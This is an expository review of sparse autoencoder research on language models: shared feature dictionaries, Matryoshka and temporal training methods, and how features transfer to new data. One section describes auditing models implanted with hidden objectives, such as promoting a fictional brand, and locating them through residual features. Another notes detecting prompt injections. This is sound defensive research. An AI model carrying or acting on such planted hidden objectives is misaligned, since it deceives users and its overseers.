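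If features mean the same thing in every model, researchers need to describe each one only once. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 features. Descriptions that were clear for at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models. In another test, a language model described 90 features separately for each model, without seeing the other descriptions. For 88 of them, it named the same concept in all four descriptions. Most of the 90 came from a set of features that the researchers had chosen partly because their activations correlated across models, so the rate of agreement for the whole dictionary is probably lower.

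Most features also lacked a description clear enough to reuse. A shared description reached a clarity of 0.9 for only 10.6% of feature-model pairs. The separate SAEs did no better, at 4% to 10%, so sharing a dictionary doesn't seem to be the cause of the low rate.

Features' causal effects matched less well between models than their meanings. Clarity scores for a feature correlated at about 0.93 between models, but scores for whether changing the feature had the described effect correlated at only 0.37. The researchers then added the same feature to each model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, while mismatched features had none. Token overlap underestimates the agreement, because models can express the same concept in different words. A feature for geological layers, for example, promoted English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents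 in Qwen. Steering moved the models towards the same concept for some features, but not for those that only detect particular words.

#### Few exclusive features by design

SharedSAE contains almost no features exclusive to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed exclusive, but only 305 of them still did in a sample of 100,000. After further checks, 24 remained that clearly responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

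The models may have more features of their own than the dictionary shows. The loss penalizes features that help reconstruct only one model, and the features together explain only about 80% of the variance, so whatever is specific to a model could be in the part that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

### A second dictionary for what the first one misses

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, search that leftover part deliberately. They train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features, the atlas, on a panel of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To audit a new model, they run the panel on the same text, compute the atlas activations $z$ from the panel alone, and fit a linear decoder $D$ that predicts the new model's activations $h$. They then train a separate SAE on the residual,

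$$r = h - D z.$$

A feature in this second dictionary describes something that the atlas and its linear decoder did not reconstruct. A crosscoder instead puts shared and exclusive features in one dictionary and separates them afterwards with a cut-off.

They built two atlases from five models, each leaving out one. This makes it possible to compare how well an atlas rebuilds a model that was in its panel and one that wasn't:

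| Model | Variance left unexplained, in panel | Variance left unexplained, held out | Added prediction loss, in panel | Added prediction loss, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Prediction loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its activations. Leaving a model out raised the unexplained variance by a similar amount for Mistral (0.24) and Qwen (0.20). But Qwen's prediction loss rose far more, so the part missing from the reconstruction mattered more to Qwen's predictions.

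Wu and Che interpret the error on a held-out model as a measure of how much of that model lies outside the panel, but some of the error probably comes from how they attach the model. When Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma to their own dictionary with only a new decoder, it reached 80% of the explained variance of Gemma's dedicated SAE, compared with 98% when Gemma also had its own encoder. The residual may therefore include features that the panel does have but that a linear decoder can't predict well enough.

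#### Finding planted objectives

To test the audits, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives through small additions to their weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to argue for Ptolemy's astronomy, and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features in the residual dictionary by how much more active each was on answers that showed the objective than on control answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model.

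Two alternative methods were also tried on Mistral. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an SAE trained on the altered model, and 9th in a crosscoder that paired that model with Llama. Removing what the models have in common seems to have made the planted objective easier to find, though an auditor who read the top 20 features would probably have found it with any of the three methods.

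The residual dictionary also had the advantage of training on transcripts in which the objective appeared constantly. For the dessert brand on Mistral, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from audit answers. The alternatives trained on 400 million tokens, where the objective was probably much rarer. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts, without first subtracting the atlas's reconstruction, would show how much the subtraction contributes. All three methods depended on knowing which prompts would bring out the objective, which a real auditor might not know.

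Suppressing the top six residual features during generation reduced the planted behavior from 100% of answers to none. The rate on control prompts was zero both before and after, which doesn't show that the intervention had no side effects. Wu and Che warn that suppression can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a fix.

The unaltered Qwen2.5 also had a group of residual features related to emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a different method and found pro-China features in a later Qwen model, which is consistent with this result. But all four panel models came from Western developers, and the atlas might have included these features if the panel had contained more models like Qwen.

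### Reusable descriptions and missing differences

A shared dictionary mainly saves work in interpretation. SharedSAE for four models has as many trainable parameters as four separate SAEs, but researchers can describe and check its 32,768 features once instead of four times. They can also apply the results to a new model after training only an encoder and a decoder. Losing about 3% of the explained variance is acceptable for someone who wants to compare how several models represent ordinary subjects.

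Relying on a dictionary of shared features is riskier for an auditor. The planted objectives were by design absent from every model in the panel, so a dictionary of what those models have in common would not be expected to include them. A high average reconstruction score wouldn't reveal the omission, because a behavior that appears on few prompts contributes little to the average.

An auditor has to check what the shared features do, as well as examining the residual. If every model in the panel has the same fault, the features behind that fault will be in the atlas, and a new model with the fault will look normal. Shared descriptions are a weaker guide to what features do than to when they fire.

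## Training methods that keep general features

Standard training lets narrow features activate in place of general ones, whether a dictionary covers one model or several. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss, the way the encoder selects features, or the activations that the SAE is trained on.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known approach is the Matryoshka SAE. Its features have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must also work as a dictionary on their own. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features and all 65,536 features.

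The encoder computes the activations once for each input. It uses BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each input. The decoder then produces five reconstructions, where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, training minimizes the sum of their squared errors:

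$$\lVert x-\hat{x}_{2048}\rVert^2+\lVert x-\hat{x}_{6144}\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert x-\hat{x}_{65536}\rVert^2.$$

The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions, so those places tend to go to features that help on many inputs.

The sum also penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, a parent concept appears on 10% of tokens and a child on 1%. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for the parent only. If that feature fires whenever the parent is present, the smallest dictionary misses just the child's part of the activation, an error of 1 on 1% of tokens. If a later feature absorbs the parent's part on those tokens, the full dictionary still reconstructs everything, but the smallest dictionary doesn't include the later feature. It then misses both parts, and its error on those tokens doubles.

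With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka SAE had a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE trained in the same way. It also needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Single-feature classifiers from Matryoshka SAEs for 35 properties, including professions and sentiment, were more accurate than those from BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level.

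The reconstructions were slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Using three levels instead of five improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but increased absorption. Using ten levels reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions and the features' descriptions clearly worse.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words, but its counterpart in an SAE with 1,000 features did not fire on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features kept the general feature intact and also had separate features for individual names. But on models trained only to play chess or Othello, Matryoshka SAEs recovered known board features no better than other types did.

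### Narrow dictionaries mix correlated concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, object that the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are prone to what they call feature hedging. These levels are narrow dictionaries, and when a dictionary has too few features to cover every concept, its features mix correlated concepts.

In the example above, the smallest dictionary already reduces its error by mixing some of the child's direction into the parent's feature. If the parent's direction is $a$ and the child's is $c$, the best single direction is roughly $a + 0.11c$. This feature is slightly wrong when the parent occurs alone, but it recovers part of the child when both are present, so the average squared error is 0.0089 instead of the 0.0100 it would be with $a$. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on a parent present in 25% of inputs and a child present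 in a fifth of those. The learned feature contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, close to the 0.24 predicted by the same calculation.

Unlike absorption, hedging comes from reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower dictionaries. Any correlation between two concepts is enough to cause it, even if they aren't parent and child. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging between positively correlated concepts that also occurred separately, where a mixed feature fires more often than a pure one. The penalty didn't help with parents and children or with concepts that tend to exclude each other.

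To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training, alongside unextended copies trained on the same text. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new features now cover. The old features shifted more along the new features' directions than along random ones, especially at widths of 4,096 and below, and the effect was still above zero at 65,536. In one SAE, an added feature fired on style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets. Random directions are a lenient comparison, though, since ordinary training noise probably also moves features mostly along directions that the activations use heavily.

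Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues propose giving the inner levels less weight in the loss so that the two effects roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level worked almost perfectly. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest.

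On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers multiplied the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards, which gives the innermost of five levels a weight of 0.32. This did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE at single-feature classification, feature splitting and one test of removing concepts. Heavier inner levels did better on a second removal test, and they don't know why. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights, proportional to the number of features each level adds, and found that absorption got worse. On their five levels, this rule would give the innermost a seventeenth of the outermost's weight. The two results are compatible if a modest reduction helps but a large one weakens the protection against absorption too much.

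### Discouraging redundant features

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep a single dictionary and add a penalty on redundancy. For each feature $i$, they find the feature $j$ with the most similar direction. With $\rho$ as their cosine similarity (or zero if that is negative), the penalty for the pair is

$$\rho^2\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x f_i(x)^2}+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x f_j(x)^2}\right),$$

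where the sums run over a batch of inputs. Suppose a concept occurs at strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one feature covers all of them, its square root is 10. If two features cover 50 tokens each, their square roots add up to 14.1. An L1 penalty can't tell these cases apart, because the total activation is 100 in both. Jin and colleagues describe their method as penalizing similar features that fire together, but as this example shows, it also penalizes similar features that take turns.

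They compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 100 active features, averaging over five training runs:

| SAE type | Absorption rate | Similarity to nearest feature | Preservation of the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

C²R removed about two-thirds of the absorption without worsening the predictions. Matryoshka SAEs removed more and worsened the predictions by only about 0.002. The low similarity between features is weaker evidence for C²R, because its penalty includes the square of that similarity. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Neighboring days of the week could be an example, if they lie on a circle.

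Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older method that picks the feature whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats on the remainder. For an activation made of 3 units of "dog" and 1 of "labrador", with the two directions at right angles, it would pick "dog" first and then "labrador". The remainder is always at right angles to the feature just picked, so the next feature captures something that one did not.

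This suits data in which parent and child features have perpendicular directions, while siblings may overlap. But the procedure alone doesn't rule out absorption. If training had produced a feature that combined "dog" and "labrador" in the right proportions, the encoder would pick it first.

In a test on 20 artificial concepts, ordinary SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate, but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. Hedging may be the reason, because mutually exclusive siblings are negatively correlated. Matching pursuit recovered both parent-child and sibling relationships unless the siblings overlapped heavily. On several image models, it also explained more variance with the same number of active features. Costa and colleagues have only preliminary results for language models, and they present the method as a way to test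 an assumption about the data rather than as a generally better SAE.

### Features that last through a passage

All these methods aim for features that are general because they cover many subtypes. A feature can also be general because it stays active through a passage. A feature for words starting with S covers thousands of words but usually switches off at the next token, while a feature for photosynthesis might stay active for a whole article but fire on almost no other subject.

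Standard SAEs treat every token separately, so nothing in their training encourages features to stay active across tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) note that the subject of a text usually changes slowly, while its grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for slowly changing information. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the model is trained to reconstruct the activation both from these features alone and from all the features together.

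An additional loss compares neighboring tokens. Let $z_t$ be the list of reserved features' activations on a token, $z_{t-1}$ the list for the token before it, and $s$ the cosine similarity of two lists. The loss for a token is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}},$$

where $j$ runs over all the passages in the batch. It is small when a token's features resemble those of its neighbor more than those of tokens from other passages. The comparison with other passages matters because the features could otherwise satisfy the loss by never changing.

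The researchers tested these SAEs on exam questions. Classifiers that used a few features identified the subject and the particular question more accurately than those built on Matryoshka or BatchTopK SAEs, and identified parts of speech about as accurately. Explained variance on Gemma 2 2B was 0.75, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for the other two. The balance between meaning and grammar depends on the settings. On Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbor raised accuracy at identifying the question by 0.11 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. The reserved features form a fairly narrow dictionary, so they may be prone to hedging.

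The finding that reserved features are steadier than the others didn't fully replicate. Bhalla and colleagues measured how much features change between neighboring tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself. On Pythia-160M, the reserved features scored 0.09 and the others 0.17. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of SAE on a near-identical version of that model and found the reverse, with 0.18 for the reserved features and 0.11 for the others. Their Gemma results agreed with the original ones.

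#### Learning a timescale for each feature

Luo and colleagues prefer not to decide in advance which features should last. In their SAE, each feature has a state that carries over from token to token. If $a_t$ is the feature's activation on token $t$, its state is

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,a_t,$$

and the decoder uses the states instead of the activations. Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 0.999 that training learns separately for each feature. At $\lambda = 0.9$, a single firing loses half its effect after about 7 tokens, and at 0.99 after about 69. If remembering earlier firings helps to reconstruct later activations, $\lambda$ tends to rise.

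Training gave most features short timescales and a small number long ones. On Gemma, the SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The slowest features carried most of the information about an exam question's subject. A classifier given only those features did nearly as well as one given features that the researchers chose using the subject labels.

The slow features also helped detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The researchers ran transcripts of such attacks through Gemma. Fast features and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best immediately after the hidden instruction, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

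However, slow features are harder to describe. On Gemma, descriptions of the slowest 1% scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. Part of the gap may come from the test, which is based on where a feature fires rather than what its state has accumulated. Slow features often fire on punctuation and conjunctions, which give few clues about the text's subject.

#### Encoding a whole turn at once

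*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages a model's activations over one turn of a conversation and trains an ordinary SAE on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out the details of single words and keeps properties that are spread over the whole turn. The paper's SAEs were trained on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with 128 features active for each turn.

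One answer in the data incorrectly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. On this answer, the turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to digit puzzles and for confidently stated falsehoods. When an ordinary SAE's feature activations were added up over the turn, the most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none of them indicated that the answer was wrong.

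Across 2,000 turns, a language model judged which of two lists of feature descriptions covered a summary of the turn more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. Broad properties describe a text well, but many other texts share them, so turn-averaged descriptions were less useful for identifying a specific turn. When the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged descriptions and 95.0% of the time with those from an ordinary SAE, using each feature's highest activation in the turn.

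Turn-averaged SAEs also lose almost all the detail about individual tokens. Their error on single tokens was 1.799, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE, on a scale where returning zero for everything would score 1. Der and colleagues therefore built a nested version in which half the features reconstruct the average and all of them reconstruct each token. Its errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the best for each. But its descriptions won only 31.5% of the comparisons for completeness, so good reconstruction at both levels didn't produce equally informative features.

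### What each method assumes about the data

A method's own training objective can make some of its gains almost automatic. The table separates those from results that depend less on the objective:

| Method | Assumption | Gain close to the objective | More independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | A few general features explain much of the variance | None of the main gains | Less first-letter absorption |
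| C²R | Features with similar directions are redundant | Less similar directions | Less first-letter absorption |
| Matching pursuit | Parents and children have perpendicular directions | Little overlap among features picked together | Recovery of known artificial concepts |
| Temporal | Meaning changes slowly and grammar quickly | Steadier features; telling passages apart | Identifying the subject |
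| Persistent | Each feature fades at a fixed rate | Steadier slow features | Identifying the subject; detecting earlier injections |
| Turn-averaged | Important properties are spread over a turn | Accurate reconstruction of averages | Recognizing incorrect answers, in one example |

For temporal SAEs, identifying which question a token came from is close to the training task, which rewards telling passages apart. The subject labels are a better test because training never uses them. For persistent SAEs, a state with a large $\lambda$ is a moving average, so it would change smoothly even if the feature fired at random. The completeness test also somewhat favors turn-averaged SAEs, because the language model that described their features was given whole turns, while the one that described ordinary features was given individual highlighted tokens.

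The evidence that a training method keeps features covering many subtypes is strongest for Matryoshka SAEs, because they are trained without first-letter labels. But first letters are very common concepts, and the features are ordered by how much they reduce the error, not by how general they are. A rare parent concept, such as requests for help with weapons, might end up in the outermost group with its children. Only the full dictionary's loss applies there, so the children could absorb the parent as easily as in an ordinary SAE.

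## Whether features and their descriptions hold on new data

Researchers usually describe a feature using one collection of text and then want to rely on the description for other kinds of text, such as medical questions or computer code. A description transfers if it still predicts when the feature fires on the new text. A detector, which turns the activations of one or more features into a yes or no, transfers if it still identifies the concept there.

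Either a feature or its description can hold on new data without the other. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of living rooms only in English text, and its description includes this restriction. The description is also correct for French text, but the feature can't detect mentions of living rooms there.

### Detecting unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested detectors for whether a question can be answered from the information given. Unanswerable questions differ widely between the datasets. In SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, they are about something the passage doesn't mention. In a set of equations, they are about a result that depends on an undefined variable. In a set about celebrities, they are about the age of someone who isn't famous.

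The researchers searched a Gemma 2 dictionary of about 131,000 features for the ones that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD examples. They also trained linear probes on the model's activations. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

The features and the probe both transferred unevenly to new datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on a second set of passage questions and did fairly well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes/no questions. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on new datasets the combinations were no better than the best single feature. The best single feature is a demanding comparison, because identifying it requires labeled examples from the new dataset.

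Even an earlier layer, where transfer from SQuAD was worse, had good features for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but the SQuAD search hadn't selected them. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good features are available. But finding a good feature for each dataset doesn't show that any one feature represents answerability. A feature for famous names, for example, would handle the celebrity questions without representing answerability. A large dictionary also contains some features that fit a concept by chance, as the SAE with random directions showed.

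The results also depend on the examples used for the search. Searching on the yes/no questions instead could make results much worse everywhere. The unanswerable questions in that set came from pairing a question with a passage from a similar example, so a detector only had to learn one kind of mismatch.

### Narrow features and accidental ones

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks. For eight of these tasks, they also used test sets that differed from the training examples. Three sets were in another language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of grammar and logic tests. Classifiers that combined several features from one SAE dictionary often did worse on these sets than logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

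One possible reason is that the classifiers relied on irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the answer during training. To test this, the researchers took the eight most useful features for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature helped a little on two tasks, but the third seemed to need all eight.

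The other possible reason is that the relevant features themselves don't transfer, and this fits the results better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with English training examples and French test examples. A feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random text with the phrase above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Dropping the irrelevant features had improved the French score by only 0.024.

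Other features work on a dataset only because of how it was assembled. A punctuation feature separated AI-written from human-written text with a score of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. It would fail on a dataset without this quirk. Logistic regression picked up the same quirk, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs.

Relying on a single feature can also be an advantage. In a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text. On the mislabeled examples, the feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did. This is probably because a one-feature detector has little to adjust during training, so wrong labels can't distort it much.

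### New combinations of familiar concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor transfer of SAEs mainly to badly learned dictionaries. Its experiments on artificial data test new combinations of concepts. For example, the training data may contain concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3.

Linear probes can fail this test as well. Let the three concepts have directions $a$, $b$ and $c$ at right angles, each with strength 1. A probe for concept 1 has to separate $a+b$ from $b+c$. The simplest way is to score each activation by its dot product with $a-c$, which gives

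$$(a-c)\cdot(a+b)=1,\qquad (a-c)\cdot(b+c)=-1,\qquad (a-c)\cdot(a+c)=0.$$

The new combination, $a+c$, falls on the boundary because the probe treats the absence of concept 3 as evidence for concept 1. More varied training data would fix this example. But when a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination.

A nonlinear method can in principle do better than a linear one. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These estimates leave out constant factors, but a typical model has around 4,000 dimensions, which falls between the two.

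An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, but it computes the activations in one step, using weights fitted to the training data. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each input $x$, finding the activations $h_i$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_i h_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |h_i|.$$

This recovered new combinations almost perfectly when the $d_i$ were the true concept directions, but it didn't close the gap when they came from a trained SAE. The main problem was therefore the SAE's directions, not its encoder.

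If so, the failures from 2025 don't show that sparse features transfer poorly in general, and better dictionaries might do well where current ones don't. However, the paper's own method of learning directions was better than an SAE only on small problems. It beat TopK SAEs on eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B, but these come from SAEBench's classification tests, which weren't designed to test new combinations. Wrong directions also may not explain the "living room" feature, since the model may represent the English phrase separately.

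Results for image models are mixed too. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on four sets of images that differed from the training data. For DINOv2, using SAE features instead of the original embeddings raised accuracy on new photos, sketches and deliberately difficult photos (from 58.2% to 61.8% on the difficult photos), but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. SAE features helped on two of the four sets for a second model and on none for a third, so they were better in only five of twelve comparisons.

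### Descriptions that leave out the context

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked the descriptions of features in a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature is described as "references to coffee" but fires on the token "coff" in general, including in "coffin". A feature for Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards or influential experiences fires on a photographer's exposure settings.

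A feature's description can also fail to show how much the feature depends on the surrounding words, as with three features related to coffee. One is labeled as covering drinks, particularly wine and coffee, but it doesn't fire on "coffee" alone. It fires mainly after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word is "poison". Another fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The third fires on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, whatever the surrounding words.

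Layer 18 alone has five coffee features. For each one, the researchers chose ten terms that fit its description particularly well, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. If the descriptions captured how the features differ, each list should have activated its own feature more than the other four. This happened for only two of the five lists.

Ronge and colleagues present selected examples, so their results don't show how common such errors are. The usual test of descriptions could easily miss them, as it can miss the gaps left by absorption. Coffins are probably rare among the texts that activate the coffee feature, and French living rooms are rare among random texts, so a description can be wrong about either and still score well.

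A stricter test is to have a language model write new texts from the description alone and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose label was about web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate it at all, because it responds to code in the Dart programming language. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

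### From islands to indentation

Dorrell derived an optimality condition that can be used to check whether a dictionary suits new text, without needing labels or descriptions. In an optimal L1 dictionary, no feature fires only when some other feature is also firing. If pairs of features break this rule on new text, the dictionary doesn't fit that text well.

The SAE for GPT-2 small that had no violations among 14 million pairs on web text also had none on English Wikipedia, but it had some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. In the French and German violations, the "parent" features are ones that fire on foreign words inside English passages in web text, such as "résumé", and the "child" features respond to English grammar. On web text, the child features almost always fire without the parent. One did so in 2,115 of its 2,129 activations. In French text, where nearly every word is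 foreign to English, the parent fires on so many words that the child never fires without it.

In the Python example, the child feature fires on islands and beaches in web text, such as "Sapelo Island", but inside nested indentation in code. Its parent fires on stray spaces in web text and on indentation in code. A likely reason is that a feature's encoder only measures how far an activation lies along one direction. Training made the child's direction pick out islands among activations from web text, but activations from indented code can lie far along it for unrelated reasons. The description "islands and beaches" could therefore be accurate for almost any web page and still be wrong for a Python file.

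A second test checks the reconstruction errors for patterns that the dictionary should have captured. It found such patterns in code but not in French or German. The SAEs were missing a direction that separates indentation from fragments of variable names. The pattern was clear in the narrowest SAE and borderline in the widest.

The first test is so lenient that passing it is weak evidence that a dictionary fits. Dorrell also applied the same SAE to layers it wasn't trained on. One layer before the training layer, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.14 to 0.30, but no pair broke the rule. Two layers after the training layer, it was 1.38, which is worse than always returning the average activation, yet only three pairs broke the rule. Reconstruction error is therefore a more sensitive sign of poor fit, although it doesn't show which features have changed their meaning.

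Chat models can have the same problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a feature for refusing requests. Researchers had identified the feature in chat conversations, and it failed to generalize to web text.

### Dictionaries for a single subject

One response is to train a dictionary on the kind of text being studied. The frequency threshold found in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests why this should help with rare concepts. Suppose a drug's name occurs once per million tokens in web text and a hundred times as often in medical text. If the same threshold applies, a dictionary trained on web text would need roughly a million features to include the drug, while one trained on medical text would need about 10,000.

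In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialized an existing dictionary instead of training one from scratch. They used about 9,000 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a web collection, then continued training the dictionary on the retrieved text. The resulting features covered more of the rare words in physics papers than features trained further on general web text.

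The choice of training text affected how well the dictionary transferred within physics. Retrieving text by shared keywords worked reasonably well for physics papers but much worse for physics instructions, which have a different format. Retrieving it by meaning worked better for both. Training repeatedly on the original physics papers improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the instructions. A specialized dictionary can therefore fit the format of its examples as well as their subject.

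The researchers also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs. If $L_i$ is the loss on input $i$, they minimized

$$\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\right).$$

For two inputs with losses of 1 and 3, this objective is close to the average of 2 when $t$ is near zero. It rises to 2.43 at $t=1$ and 2.86 at $t=5$, so the input with the higher loss matters most when $t$ is high. Muhamed and colleagues found that using this objective made it easier to detect concepts, especially rare ones, but made control over them somewhat less precise.

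In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on medical text reconstructed activations better than SAEs trained on broader data, and their features matched clinical concepts more closely. This supports using specialized SAEs to study only medical text. It doesn't show how the features would behave on other text, and dictionaries trained on different mixtures of data can differ in half or more of their features.

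Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested transfer within medicine. They trained SAEs on embeddings from one medical collection, with an added loss that rewards matching questions to relevant documents, and then searched five other collections. On the original collection, the least sparse SAEs did best. They allowed as many active features as the embedding has dimensions, which is still fewer than the dictionary contains. For one of the embedding models, allowing that many active features gave no benefit on the three least similar collections, which include questions from online forums. Bouchacourt and Brison suggest that sparsity limits overfitting to the training collection. They also report that feature descriptions still predicted when the features fired on the new collections. However, all six collections concern medicine or biology, so they differ from each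 other much less than prose differs from code.

General dictionaries can also transfer further than the "living room" feature suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) detected toxic text using public SAEs for Gemma 2 that weren't trained for this task. They summed each feature's activations over the text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained classifiers on the results for all features. Classifiers trained on English worked reasonably well on Spanish, Russian and German, with F1 scores 15–20% below those of classifiers trained on the target language. Translating the text into English first didn't help.

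These results are compatible with a dictionary that contains both English-only and multilingual features, since a classifier given all of them can use either kind. Classifiers that used every feature got the highest scores, but those that used only 10 to 50 selected features did better on average across languages, and their scores varied less.

Gallifant and colleagues also found that SAE features outperformed the model's own activations, which conflicts with the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues. They suggest that the choice of features and the task may explain the difference. Their comparison may also have favored the SAEs, which used every token of the text, while the baseline used only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let only the SAE classifiers use all tokens, the SAE classifiers outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of datasets. This share fell to 8.7% when the baseline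 also used all tokens.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The right remedy depends on why a description failed. The "living room" feature is too narrow for its task. Adding "in English" to its description would make the description accurate, but detecting living rooms in French would still require another feature or a probe trained on several languages. The Dart feature's description was too broad, and correcting it is enough for anyone who wants to know what the feature does. The description "references to coffee" is also wrong, but correcting it would mainly show that the feature detects coffee poorly.

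The island feature's description is accurate for the kind of text the dictionary was trained on, so this failure comes from the training data. Adding "indentation in code" to the description would cover this case, but no one could list everything the feature might respond to in unfamiliar material. Training the dictionary on code as well is a better remedy.

*DECODE* (2026) similarly distinguishes descriptions that omit a shared context, such as topic or tone, from features whose examples have no coherent pattern. A feature could be wrongly placed in the second category when its examples come from several kinds of text. The island feature, for example, follows one clear pattern on web pages and another in code, and would seem incoherent only to someone who mixed the two.

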